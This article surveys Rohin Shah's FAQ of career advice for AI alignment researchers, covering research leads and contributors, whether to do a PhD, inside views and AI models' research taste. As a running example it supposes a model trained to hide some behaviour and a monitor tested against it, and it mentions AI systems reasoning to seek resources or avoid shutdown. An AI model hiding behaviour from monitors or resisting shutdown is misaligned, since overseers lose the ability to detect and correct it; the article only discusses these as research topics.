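# Rohin Shah's FAQ of advice for AI alignment researchers

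## What the FAQ is and how its text has changed

*FAQ: Advice for AI Alignment Researchers* is a page on the personal website of Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Shah answers career questions from newcomers to alignment research, such as what kinds of jobs exist, what skills each one requires, and what a PhD would teach them.

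Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. This is difficult partly because developers train a model until it behaves well on the cases they look at, which doesn't guarantee that it will behave well on other cases, or on work too hard for a person to check. 80,000 Hours, in its *AI safety technical research career review* (2023), adds that any practical solution must keep the safer system useful enough to compete with less safe ones, and must continue to work as systems improve.

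80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, estimated that around 300 people were then working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. A field that small has few employers and no standard training, so newcomers write to people already in it, who end up repeating the same answers. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, opens *AGI safety career advice* (2023) by explaining that people often ask him for such advice and that the post summarises what he most commonly tells them. Shah had published his FAQ about two years earlier.

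### Shah and the questions he answers

Shah did his PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In his Effective Altruism Forum biography, he describes his research at the center as building AI systems that learn to assist a person without initially knowing what that person wants. He was still a student in August 2019, when AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed him for *Conversation with Rohin Shah*.

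By then Shah already had readers through the Alignment Newsletter, which he started in 2018. Each week it summarized new alignment research and gave opinions on it, and he wrote most of it himself. It had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to its EA Forum entry, which was several times the 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people in the field. Robert Miles recorded an audio edition, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, which reached issue 173 in July 2022. After four years of publicly summarizing the field's papers, Shah was an obvious person to ask about joining it. He moved from Berkeley to DeepMind as a research scientist on its technical AGI safety team, which he now leads, and he described its hiring needs to Rob Wiblin in an interview published in June 2026.

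*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Charlie Rogers-Smith, 2022) contains the fullest acknowledged copy of the FAQ, a passage under the heading "Types of alignment work". The quotations from Shah here come from that copy, so they show the page as it stood in the spring of 2022. It may have changed since.

Shah addresses people considering direct technical work and explicitly sets aside AI governance, field-building (recruiting and training other people) and what he calls meta work. He lists six "rough paths". Four are for research leads, who mainly choose and direct projects, and research contributors, who mainly carry them out, with a theoretical and an empirical path for each. The other two are professor and software engineer.

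Theoretical work is alignment research done by conceptual or mathematical reasoning. Shah means projects that a person can finish with a lot of thinking and writing and maybe a little programming. Mathematical work tends to produce a proof of a theorem or a new mathematical framework. Conceptual work is closer to philosophy, and mathematics is one good way to tell whether the researcher has solved the problem. Paul Christiano, whom Rogers-Smith cites as an example of someone able to set a new research agenda, moved toward theoretical work in 2021. In his *AMA*, an open question session that spring, he said he had left the AI company OpenAI largely to work on conceptual and theoretical issues in alignment.

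Empirical alignment research uses experiments on AI models. Shah says these projects typically achieve or explain something new with current machine-learning systems. For instance, a researcher might train a model to hide some behaviour, then test whether a monitoring method catches it. In practice, empirical and conceptual work differ in how soon a researcher learns of a mistake. The experiment shows whether the monitoring method caught the behaviour, whereas a conceptual argument can stay wrong for years without being exposed. Shah asks more of theorists because they lack this feedback from reality. He says they need "extremely strong epistemics", meaning good habits of forming and checking beliefs, as well as a strong knowledge of alignment.

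The rest of the page is harder to reconstruct. A footnote in Rogers-Smith's draft of the guide refers readers to Shah's question "What skills will I learn from a PhD?" The footnote also defines research taste as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing, but that definition is Rogers-Smith's own ("my best definition so far"). The abstract in a bibliography entry for Shah (2021), *FAQ*, says that the page also discusses mentorship and independent research as substitutes for a PhD, and that it says contributors only occasionally become leads. A language model wrote the abstract, so it is decent evidence that Shah covers these topics but poor evidence of what he says about them.

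In the copied passage, Shah does not rank theory against experiment, recommend a research agenda, or set out a course of study, though newcomers will want guidance on these. Rogers-Smith supplies much of it in the rest of his guide, drawing on Adam Gleave, Neel Nanda, Dan Hendrycks and others as well as on Shah. He also lists the work Shah sets aside, including policy, security, forecasting and grant-making, and thinks great work in one of those areas is probably better than mediocre technical work.

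Readers can easily credit Shah with more of the guide than he wrote, because both men write in the first person and the "I" changes from Shah to Rogers-Smith without notice at the heading after the copied passage. Rogers-Smith, for example, wrote the advice about the publication record a student needs for a top-20 PhD programme.

### Dating the text

Shah's *FAQ* was online by 26 April 2021, and perhaps almost four months earlier. Its bibliography entry gives the date as 4 January 2021. Shah posted a link to the page on 26 April on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, according to the site's index of career posts, Multicore's *Careers*. The Alignment Forum's copy of *Careers* lists the same post. Both dates could be right, since Shah may have put the page up in January and announced it in April. The April date is more reliable because the forum records it automatically,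 while the bibliography gives no basis for the January date.

Shah must have edited the FAQ after that. In the copied passage, he says that in April 2022 he could name ten people without PhDs who were working as research leads and seemed clearly worth funding. He must have written this between April and 4 June 2022, when Rogers-Smith published his guide.

The inference assumes that the "I" who counted ten people is Shah, and there are decent reasons to think so. Rogers-Smith places the passage under Shah's name, and whoever wrote it knows how a DeepMind employee gets permission to lead a project (by convincing a manager and collaborators). The machine-written abstract of Shah's page also mentions several research leads without PhDs. A smaller doubt is that Shah, who gave Rogers-Smith feedback on the guide, could have supplied a new count for it without changing his own page. But his feedback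 also makes the copy more trustworthy in general, because he could have objected if it misstated him.

The mention of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also helps date the text, though less. Christiano founded ARC in 2021, after leaving OpenAI, to do theoretical alignment research. Rogers-Smith's copy describes it as the only place Shah knows of that employs theoretical research contributors. The bracketed words "as of May 2022" that follow look like Rogers-Smith's addition, but ARC itself was probably on Shah's page, because the abstract of Shah's *FAQ* makes the same exception for it. A page finished on 4 January 2021 could hardly have mentioned ARC, so if that date is right, the bibliography gives the date of an earlier version with the abstract of a later one. If the page first went up in late April, ARC could have been there from the start, and only the count of ten people would then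 point to an edit.

The wording differs between the copies too. Where Rogers-Smith has "research contributor" and "theoretical", the abstract has "research helper" and "conceptual". The language model that wrote the abstract probably paraphrased the page, as language models do when they summarise. Shah may instead have renamed the roles at some point. Rogers-Smith could also have changed them, since he calls the passage "almost all copied" in the published guide and "adapted from Rohin Shah" in the draft. That seems less likely, because he put square brackets around changes as small as "research" before "leads" and "Anthropic" after "OpenAI", so he would probably have marked a change to the main terms. Two substitutions are slightly better evidence of an edit than one, but they don't show which wording came first, because the entry doesn't give the date the model wrote the abstract or the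 version of the page it used.

It is also unclear whether the title has changed. The page's web address contains the words "career advice" and Rogers-Smith calls it Shah's "Career FAQ", while the link post and the bibliography have only "Advice". Shah may have shortened the title, or he may just have chosen a longer address.

These changes don't show that Shah changed his mind. ARC's appearance on the page reflects a change in the field, which had gained an employer for theorists. The count of ten people is an edit, but without an earlier count to compare it with, readers can't tell from it whether Shah had come to think a PhD more or less necessary. If Shah did change "helper" to "contributor", he may only have chosen a politer name for the same job.

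### How the text spread

By the spring of 2024, the link post had 67 points, LessWrong's measure of readers' votes, and two comments, according to Multicore's index. John Wentworth's guide to independent alignment research, from November 2021, had 346 points and 38 comments. Rogers-Smith's guide got a similar response to Shah's post on the same forum, with 68 points and one comment, but other people reused it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published a narrated edition of Rogers-Smith's guide "with minor updates by Adam Jones". Someone who finds Shah's list of roles there may be getting a version edited by both Rogers-Smith and Jones.

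AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site also known as Stampy, links directly to Shah's page under *How can I do conceptual, mathematical, or philosophical work on AI alignment?*, in a list of guides that also includes Rogers-Smith's. Rogers-Smith's guide contains a copy of Shah's advice, which may differ from Shah's own page because he can revise that page at any time. The copy still mentions the ten people he could name in April 2022 and the one employer he knew of for theoretical contributors.

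## Research leads and research contributors

In the passage copied in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Shah separates research leads from research contributors by what employers mainly expect of them. Leads should choose and lead good projects, and contributors should carry projects out quickly. Shah adds that these activities can't be fully separated, so leads still need some skill in execution and contributors some skill in choosing how to move forward.

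Suppose a lead wants to know whether a monitoring method can catch a model that hides some behaviour. A contributor builds the experiment, and the monitor catches nothing. The method may not work, the code may have a bug, or the model may never have learned to hide the behaviour. The contributor has to decide what to check, and will make many such decisions before there is a result worth showing. The lead needs to know enough about experiments to guess whether the project will take two weeks or six months, and to judge whether to believe the result.

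Shah says he divides the roles this way mainly because people with PhDs tend to fill the lead roles. So the distinction is largely a tool for career planning, and it is most useful where the two jobs call for different training.

### What each path involves

Shah described the paths and graded the skills that most of them need, as the table shows. "ML engineering" means writing and debugging code that trains machine-learning models. The hiring tests and the advice on preparation come from Rogers-Smith, who got most of the tests from employers.

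| Path | Research taste | Knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical lead | Extremely strong | Strong on alignment | Perhaps a little |
| Empirical lead | Strong | Strong on alignment and machine learning | Moderate, including ML engineering |
| Empirical contributor | Moderate | Moderate on alignment | Strong, and most jobs need strong ML engineering |
| Professor | Strong | Strong on AI | Rarely tested, but usually needed during the PhD |

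Empirical contributors carry out projects that others propose, usually at a company such as DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, or at a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. Employers mostly test their engineering. DeepMind's safety team, in a recruiting post that Rogers-Smith quotes, said it would probably interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Andy Jones of Anthropic asked whether an applicant could, in a few weeks, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. A staff member at Redwood thought it was enough to be able to implement a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

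Jones's test could discourage people unnecessarily. Rogers-Smith explains that it identifies people Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in their first week, so a beginner who fails it may still reach that level. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* repeats the test, but in one place makes it harder than Jones did by specifying a "complex" feature or a "very serious" bug.

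To prepare, Rogers-Smith recommends replicating a few well-known papers. Beginners already know that the method works and what good performance looks like, so a poor result usually means they made a mistake in the replication. He suggests training a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from existing code, and then writing the transformer from scratch. He would leave reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, until later. He advises anyone planning to spend a couple of hundred hours on this to show the plan to a lab they want to join, and to publish the code afterwards. These tests date from 2022 or earlier, when applicants had to write most of that code by hand.

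Empirical leads propose the projects. The usual route to this role is a PhD, so most newcomers who aim for it must first get into a programme. Rogers-Smith estimates that a student needs a first-author workshop paper and roughly a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML for a decent chance at a top-20 machine-learning programme. He tells students to get these by working on a topic that interests their supervisor, because pursuing their own ideas at that stage is risky and gets them little mentoring. Future leads therefore start by carrying out other people's projects, much as contributors do, so someone who can't yet choose between the two roles can wait without losing much. A professor is a lead who also teaches and supervises graduate students, and needs a PhD.

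Software engineers support research. For example, they build tools for models too large to fit on one chip, or tidy a codebase so that experiments run faster. Shah suggests aiming for this role only if someone already has the skills or can learn them quickly, or has some reason to expect to become world-class at it but not at the other paths. Rogers-Smith is more encouraging to experienced engineers. He says a strong one might get some ML engineering jobs without any machine-learning experience, and quotes Anthropic's view that machine learning is "the easy bit".

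Rogers-Smith has little advice for theoretical leads and admits it ("I don't really know, sorry"). His best sign of fit is whether someone could have got into a top PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had spent their undergraduate years preparing. He also suggests spending about 50 hours reading on one alignment topic, such as eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows), and another 50 trying to say something new about it. The aim is to find out whether the work is enjoyable and feels productive, so a beginner who produces little shouldn't conclude much from that. He considers theory the riskier path because it builds fewer transferable skills and earns less credibility outside the alignment community.

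For theoretical contributors, Shah refers readers to the hiring post of ARC, the only employer he knew of for that role. 80,000 Hours reports that ARC was open to people with no research background. ARC looked for creativity, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, a lot of prior thought about alignment, and experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts.

A reader who commented on Rogers-Smith's guide would add social scientists to the list, because work on honest AI soon runs into questions about what counts as acceptable evidence. The same reader would also add people who recruit and manage the human labellers who judge models' answers. Neither group fits easily under "lead" or "contributor", although a project can fail if it lacks either one.

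### Hard cases

Shah distinguishes research leads from research contributors in two ways, by what their employer expects of them and by the work they do. The classifications differ for a research engineer at DeepMind who persuades a manager and collaborators to back a project. Shah says DeepMind allowed this in 2022 but explicitly expected only its research scientists to lead projects. By his definition the engineer remains a contributor, because engineers, unlike scientists, can do their job well without ever proposing anything. But when he counts people without PhDs who work as leads, he goes by what their work is "best categorized" as, which makes the engineer a lead for as long as the project lasts. Both usages are reasonable, since an employer's expectations determine how it will judge a new hire, while the work someone has done is better evidence of whether they can lead.

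Other companies have no such titles. Shah gives OpenAI as his example, and Rogers-Smith adds Anthropic. Both companies used "Member of Technical Staff" for everyone, so an applicant couldn't tell from the title which job it was. The applicant would have learned more by asking who proposed the team's last few projects, and what happens to someone who implements well but proposes nothing.

Rogers-Smith goes further and says the boundary between research and engineering was already "dissolving" at these two companies. He thinks this is partly because they care less about a PhD as a signal of ability, and partly because their research depends more on engineering, especially scaling models up, than on finding novel directions. If the companies don't care whether a lead has a PhD, Shah's main reason for separating the roles no longer applies there. The point about engineering weakens the distinction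 less, because someone at a company that mostly scales models still has to decide which experiments are worth running, even if that person is an engineer. Choosing experiments and carrying them out are therefore still different skills, but beginners may find that employers don't hire for them separately.

Hardly anyone offers theorists a contributor's job, perhaps because theoretical projects are hard to hand over. An empirical lead can describe an experiment and let someone else build it, but by the time a theorist has made a question precise enough to delegate, much of the work is done. A newcomer to theory may therefore have to choose their own problems much earlier than a newcomer to experiments. Rogers-Smith would look for a strong conceptual researcher to learn from. He thinks that is probably better than a PhD without an exceptional supervisor, and that a good PhD is probably better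 than working alone.

80,000 Hours adopted Shah's distinction in a career review that Shah and Rogers-Smith both helped with. Its earlier *AI safety researcher career review*, from November 2021, used the term "research lead" for the eventual goal of a single path that began with a job at a top research centre. The later review treats lead and contributor as different aims from the start, for both empirical and theoretical work. 80,000 Hours thinks leads probably have more impact in general, but expects personal fit to matter more.

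The review also finds more theoretical contributors than Shah did. It mentions some at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and says most are probably in academia, for example as PhD students on relevant projects. The field had grown by 2023, but some of the difference comes from counting students, whom Shah's list leaves out. The review also says that the boundary between contributors and leads is "increasingly blurry" at some large labs. It draws on Rogers-Smith's guide, so this probably shouldn't count as a second, independent observation.

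80,000 Hours has since updated the review, which now lists the UK's AI Security Institute, a name adopted in 2025. But its entry tests for DeepMind and Anthropic are still the ones Rogers-Smith quoted in 2022. The job titles and PhD requirement in Shah's text are just as old, so an applicant should check them against a current advert.

### How much each role needs its own view

An inside view is a model of a question that a person has worked out for themselves rather than taken on trust. Rogers-Smith says that the more control people have over the direction of their work, the more they need an inside view, so leads need one much more than contributors. He reports that DeepMind was happy to talk to contributors with very basic alignment knowledge, who might only be able to explain, for example, why AI systems with quite different goals could all have reason to seek resources or avoid being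 switched off. Such a contributor has to trust DeepMind to choose valuable projects.

Shah worries about people who never get beyond that trust. In a passage that Rogers-Smith quotes, he describes researchers who enter an area, spend a few minutes or hours wondering why others work on it, and then stay for years without checking how their own work is supposed to help. He expects this to make much of their work "orders of magnitude less useful" than it could be.

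Neel Nanda thinks people overrate inside views. He studies the internal workings of AI models and now leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. While at Anthropic, Nanda wrote in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that the pressure to think everything through for himself had almost made him give up on the field. Shah wrote a long comment on Nanda's later post, *Concrete advice for forming inside views on AI safety*.

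Nanda doubts that forming an inside view leads to truer beliefs, though he assumes this is the obvious reason to form one. Inside views feel true to the people who hold them, but many of those people contradict each other, so they can't all be right. He predicts that a newcomer would do better by taking a majority vote among five respected alignment researchers, or even by picking one of the five at random and adopting all of that person's beliefs.

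Shah rejects the assumption. He thinks the reason to form an inside view is that it enables better research, and he points out that Nanda's earlier post said this too. He then quotes his own example, which is probably from the FAQ, since he calls it a "section" that he should edit and Rogers-Smith sends readers to the FAQ for the same subject. In the example, Bob, a newcomer, asks Alice, an expert, what is most valuable to work on. Alice has a detailed model of how AI could go wrong and what might prevent it, but she has to compress it into a short answer, "robustness of neural networks" (roughly, making them behave well on unfamiliar inputs). If Bob then starts a robustness project, he will probably improve some kind of robustness that Alice didn't have in mind and that does nothing for alignment.

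Suppose instead that Bob thinks the problem through and favours impact regularization, which means penalising an AI system for large side effects. Alice is still more likely to be right about which area matters more, and Shah says Bob should bet on her if he has to bet. But Bob has to decide what to work on. Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress on robustness, which he doesn't understand in the way Alice does, and a 50% chance on impact regularization. Robustness would be the better choice only if progress there were worth more than 50 times as much as progress on impact regularization, and Shah thinks it probably isn't.

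The conclusion depends heavily on invented numbers. Rogers-Smith believes that even within areas like robustness, some directions are orders of magnitude more valuable than others. If whole areas differ that much, a factor of 50 is possible, and it matters a lot whether Bob or Alice is right. So Shah is too quick to call the debate about deference "mostly irrelevant" to doing good research. But large differences within robustness also make Bob less likely to find the right project from Alice's short answer alone, which is why Shah puts his chances so low.

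Bob's chances also improve if Alice mentors him while he carries out her agenda, which Shah says would probably have more direct impact than either of the other options. If her guidance raised p to 25%, for example, progress on robustness would need to be worth only twice as much. As a research contributor under Alice, Bob would not need most of her model because she could correct him.

They are closer on most of Nanda's other premises:

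- Nanda says nobody can form an inside view without deferring to anyone, because a question like when AGI will arrive involves economics, hardware, politics and more. Shah agrees, and says he defers to others on some of the data behind his own view of AI timelines.
- Nanda thinks it is much more important to understand other people's views than to evaluate them. Shah finds it hard to imagine understanding a view well enough to predict what its holder would say next while being unable to evaluate it. Nanda answers that he can follow an argument for early AGI from the premise that scaling will continue to work, without knowing why people believe the premise. Shah would call that not fully understanding the view, and considers the disagreement mostly semantic.
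- Nanda warns that people get very stressed about forming inside views. Shah asks how many, and Nanda guesses 40%, while admitting that the people he hears from aren't a representative sample.
- Nanda says inside views develop best alongside practical work, and not by "locking yourself in your room for months". Shah says that is more or less how he formed his, by reading, thinking and talking to other graduate students, since nobody can run experiments on AGI. Nanda accepts that his advice may not suit everyone.

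Nanda also says he knows people who do great safety work without an inside view. Shah can think of some, but they work on projects under mentors who do have one, and he can't think of any who do great independent research. Nanda then agrees that anyone trying to become a research lead needs an inside view, regardless of how accurate it is, and says he had undersold this. He had been writing partly for people in policy, operations and community building. Shah would ask only that they understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions.

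For a first project, a beginner who can get a good mentor should usually take one of the mentor's projects, even without a settled opinion on whether it is the best available. Nanda recommends asking the mentor how, concretely, the research reduces the risk from AI, then repeating the answer in one's own words until the mentor stops correcting it. A beginner without a mentor should prefer a problem they can connect to a reduction in risk over one that an expert merely named. Shah thinks it is also fairly reasonable to choose an area on trust and build an inside view only of that area. To build one, Nanda suggests repeatedly breaking a large claim into smaller ones. Shah likes this as a measure of how detailed someone's view is, but warns that a beginner's first breakdown will be bad and will change over time.

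## Research taste and the case for a PhD

Shah separates the two roles because most leads have PhDs, and his case for a PhD starts from that observation. At DeepMind this was partly because research scientists were required to have one. But in the passage copied in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, he reports the same pattern at organisations without that requirement. He thinks this is because PhD students learn "research skills that are hard to learn by other routes".

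Shah doesn't want to overstate this, and offers his ten leads without PhDs as exceptions. Ten isn't many, but the field was small and presumably only a minority of its researchers were leads. He adds that several of the ten could plausibly do much better work in five years if they got a PhD instead of carrying on as they were. So the ten show that people can lead without a PhD, but they are weak evidence that a PhD wouldn't have helped them.

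Shah's explanation is shakier than his observation. The best PhD programmes mostly admit students who have already published research, so their graduates would probably include many future leads even if they learned nothing there. Employers without a formal requirement may also prefer applicants with PhDs. To separate what students learn from who gets in, someone would have to compare similar people who did and didn't do a PhD. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, who posts on the forum as technicalities, suggested a way to do this in *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* (2022). He would find people who can't decide whether to accept a PhD offer and ask them to let chance decide. He called his design "slow and daft" and invited readers to think of a better one.

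### What research taste is and how people learn it

Rogers-Smith thinks the main benefit of a PhD is that students develop research taste and skills, ideally until they can set and carry out a good alignment agenda of their own. He uses "taste" to mean only judgement about which questions are worth pursuing. Nanda uses it more broadly in *My research process* to mean good judgement in any open-ended research decision, such as which odd result to follow up. In the example of the monitor that catches nothing, Rogers-Smith's definition covers the lead's original decision to study monitors, while Nanda's also covers the contributor's decision about what to check first.

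Nanda expects people to learn to make the smaller decisions much faster, because they find out sooner whether they were right. An experiment may give an answer within hours or days, but it can take months or years to learn whether the project was a good idea. Chris Olah, who also studies the inner workings of AI models, says in *Research Taste Exercises* that it often takes several months of work to truly test an idea. He calls asking a mentor "a cheap proxy".

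Adam Gleave's case for PhDs centres on developing research taste. He makes it in a 2024 post that his co-authors, Ortega and McGowan, drafted from conversations with him. A student who tests an idea alone may wait six months for the result, while an experienced mentor should have an immediate sense of how promising it is. Over a five-year PhD, a student could get feedback on a couple of hundred ideas from a mentor, compared with about ten from testing them alone.

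A mentor's judgement is less reliable than a result, though. In 2026 Anthropic built a test of research judgement from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. It looked for pairs on which researchers agreed, but still estimated that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This supports Gleave's advice to learn the reasoning of as many good researchers as possible, not just the advisor's. Nanda suggests predicting the mentor's answer before asking, then finding out what the mentor knew whenever the prediction was wrong.

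### How much depends on the advisor

Leech was doing a PhD mainly to acquire taste, but he doubted that most students would. He guessed that a PhD has a 70% chance of improving a student's taste if the advisor has good taste and is available, and a 20% chance across all students. These numbers imply that at most two students in seven have such an advisor (0.2 ÷ 0.7), and fewer if some students without one also improve.

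Shah answered about 95% in both cases, assuming that the student starts at Berkeley straight after a bachelor's or master's degree and that any improvement at all counts. He thought students could learn without much help from their advisor because they often talk with other PhD students, and they try lots of projects quickly and see what comes of them. They also read many papers, but he was a bit sceptical that they pick up taste that way. He acknowledged that Berkeley might explain much of his optimism, since he didn't know other universities well.

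Leech agreed about Berkeley and said he had been assuming, without saying so, roughly the world's top 200 universities. He then proposed the harder test of whether a PhD improves taste more than four or more years of independent work alongside a full-time job. This is a better test, because almost anyone who spends years on research will improve somewhat, and a newcomer has to choose between alternatives. The exchange ended there, and neither gave a new estimate. Shah's 95% therefore does little to support his claim that these skills are hard to learn elsewhere. His reasons support it more, since someone working alone in the evenings has no fellow students and can't try many projects.

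### Learning to lead without a PhD

Gleave thinks the alternatives to a PhD are usually worse for people who want to become research leads. Independent researchers can choose their own problems, but by default they work alone and struggle to get enough of anyone's time. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Research contributors learn engineering faster than PhD students, but their managers often set the agenda and leave them little room to explore their own ideas. He still recommends that route to anyone who wants to be a really strong contributor, and says a year or two of it can be a good start for a future lead who is willing to take a large pay cut later. He also thinks an engineering job at a top AI safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

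Nanda's career is an obvious counterexample. At 26 he was leading a DeepMind team under Shah with only an undergraduate degree, and he told 80,000 Hours, half joking, that the most important thing had been "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD". According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a German programme, the head of interpretability at Anthropic has no graduate degree either. But both work in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, where Gleave expects people to lose least by working without a mentor because experiments give quick feedback. Nanda also credits luck, since he joined the field when it was tiny. Both careers are therefore weak evidence for a newcomer to conceptual research. Even *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, which argues that fewer people should do one, grants that students build taste by having ideas and watching them fail.

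Some commenters on Gleave's post thought companies were the better place to learn. They expected industry to train many more alignment researchers than universities, and one judged five years as a research engineer to be about as good as most PhDs for learning research, and probably somewhat better. An OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree described getting mentorship from a manager and advice from many other researchers, but warned that this was unusual. Another commenter, who had friends at Google and DeepMind, doubted that either was a natural place to train researchers from scratch. These are impressions of particular companies, and an applicant can check them by asking whether junior staff can test their own ideas. Short mentoring programmes such as MATS also help, but their supervision lasts months rather than the years a PhD provides.

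The harshest commenter said that many PhD students learn bad methods and a habit of writing obscurely, and sometimes face incentives to commit fraud, so almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD under a bad advisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such advisors, and should ask an advisor's current students hard questions before accepting an offer. But he disagreed that almost any other job would be better, because even without a brilliant advisor, PhD students learn some simple habits, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds, and reporting confidence intervals. He said these are often missing from safety research by people who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. Most students he had seen under flawed advisors turned out fine, though he admitted that admissions might explain this.

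That is a good defence of PhDs as training in rigour, but Gleave concedes that they do very little to teach students to judge whether a project matters for safety. A student can become very good at predicting which experiments will work and still choose one that reduces no risk. To make up for this, he suggests internships on safety teams, safety conferences, and reading groups that debate other people's research agendas. Another commenter, with a PhD in a field related to psychology, thought that students usually spent less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. If that is even roughly right, most students have to take the initiative to practise choosing problems.

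PhDs also make many people unhappy. Marius Hobbhahn, who had started one, told Leech that he usually recommends against it, because people can learn most of the same skills elsewhere "with less suffering". One of Gleave's commenters said that almost everyone they knew who avoided a PhD did so for personal reasons or because AGI might come soon, not because they doubted the training. Gleave, who enjoyed his own PhD, answered that much of the strain comes from trying to create something new with little feedback, which future leads face anywhere. His impression is that independent researchers may fare just as badly, though people in more structured jobs often do better. Anyone who needs that structure should probably take the job, even if they become a lead more slowly. Rogers-Smith similarly advises against a PhD for people who don't expect to do well with lots of freedom, weak incentives and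 possibly poor support.

### Whether there is enough time

Gleave estimates that it takes about five years to become a research lead, so the plan looks unattractive if AI will transform the world within five years and much better if it will take ten. One commenter objected that people confuse "within ten years" with "in ten years", when a change within ten years could come as soon as next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. For example, a PhD that made someone's research three times as good could be worthwhile even if it halved the time they had left to do it.

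The factor of three is only that commenter's supposition, but it makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Let T be the number of years, from now, in which a person's research would still be useful. Someone who starts work immediately produces T units. Someone who first does a five-year PhD, and produces nothing useful during it, produces 3(T − 5), or nothing if T is less than five. The two are equal when T is 7.5. If research during the PhD counts at half the normal rate, it adds 2.5 units and the break-even point falls to 6.25 years. A smaller benefit from the PhD makes a big difference:

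| Factor by which the PhD raises later output | Break-even T, PhD work worth nothing | Break-even T, PhD work at half rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 7.5 years | 6.25 years |

Uncertainty about T doesn't by itself favour skipping the PhD. Suppose T is equally likely to be 4 or 12, and work done during the PhD is worth nothing. Starting immediately produces 8 units on average. Doing the PhD first produces either nothing or 21, which averages 10.5. If T were certain to be 8, the PhD would produce only 9, so the uncertainty favours the PhD here. A short T can't push the student's output below zero, while each extra year after the PhD adds three units. But in this example the PhD comes out ahead only if it multiplies later output by more than about 2.3.

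Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, made a similar calculation from public forecasts of AGI. At the time, forecasters gave a 91% chance that AGI hadn't already arrived and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years later. A six-year delay would therefore keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, and would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled a person's impact. Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought even this made a PhD look worse than it is, because students do some useful research along the way. The forecasts are almost four years old, so the method is more useful than the numbers.

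Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that Lawsen was treating a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. Todd thinks earlier work is worth more because the field is growing and because some research has to be done in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten. For community building, he estimated that doing a year's work one year earlier makes it 10–20% more valuable. If the same is true of research, the 7.5-year break-even point rises to about 8.8 years at 10% and 12.5 years at 20%, and at 25% the PhD never breaks even.

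Lawsen answered that other considerations support the opposite conclusion. People working shortly before AGI will have a much better picture of what it looks like, and leads may become more valuable as junior researchers join and need direction. It's also easier to drop out of a PhD when forecasts shorten than to start one late. Todd accepted that later work could gain value in some ways. Neither estimated the combined effect, which could easily be large enough to change the answer for someone who expects T to be around eight years.

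### AI models' research taste

A would-be lead could also run out of time if AI models become better than people at deciding what research to do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of this ability. It defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but measures only the last two.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make a model misbehave. The model being tested describes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the results, so differences in coding ability mostly don't affect the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computation on a single high-end chip, or 120 hours in total. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with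 the same coding agent under the same limits and without AI help in planning experiments, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, so it typically needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above the experts' level. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months.

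Nanda would count many of these decisions as research taste, so models are already good at part of what a student learns in a PhD. They were weaker at one of the habits Gleave credits to PhDs. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. But Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

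A research lead must first make a harder decision, which is whether a problem is worth solving. Nobody had to decide this in Jaffe and Sherburn's study, because they gave everyone a problem and a fast, reliable score. A lead considering the monitoring project must decide whether it deserves six months, and whether catching a model that researchers trained to hide something would teach them much about catching one that learned to hide things on its own. They have no score to check those decisions against. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

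They also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. But the experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive. It may just be hard to invent something in 40 hours of computation.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues came closer to testing how models choose problems. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to the researchers' but did far worse at matching their concrete ideas. This is some evidence that choosing problems is still harder for models than choosing experiments. However, the comparison measures how closely a proposal resembles what other researchers went on to do, so a lead with unusually good taste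 might also score badly by proposing something valuable that the field had overlooked.

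## What Shah says his team needs now

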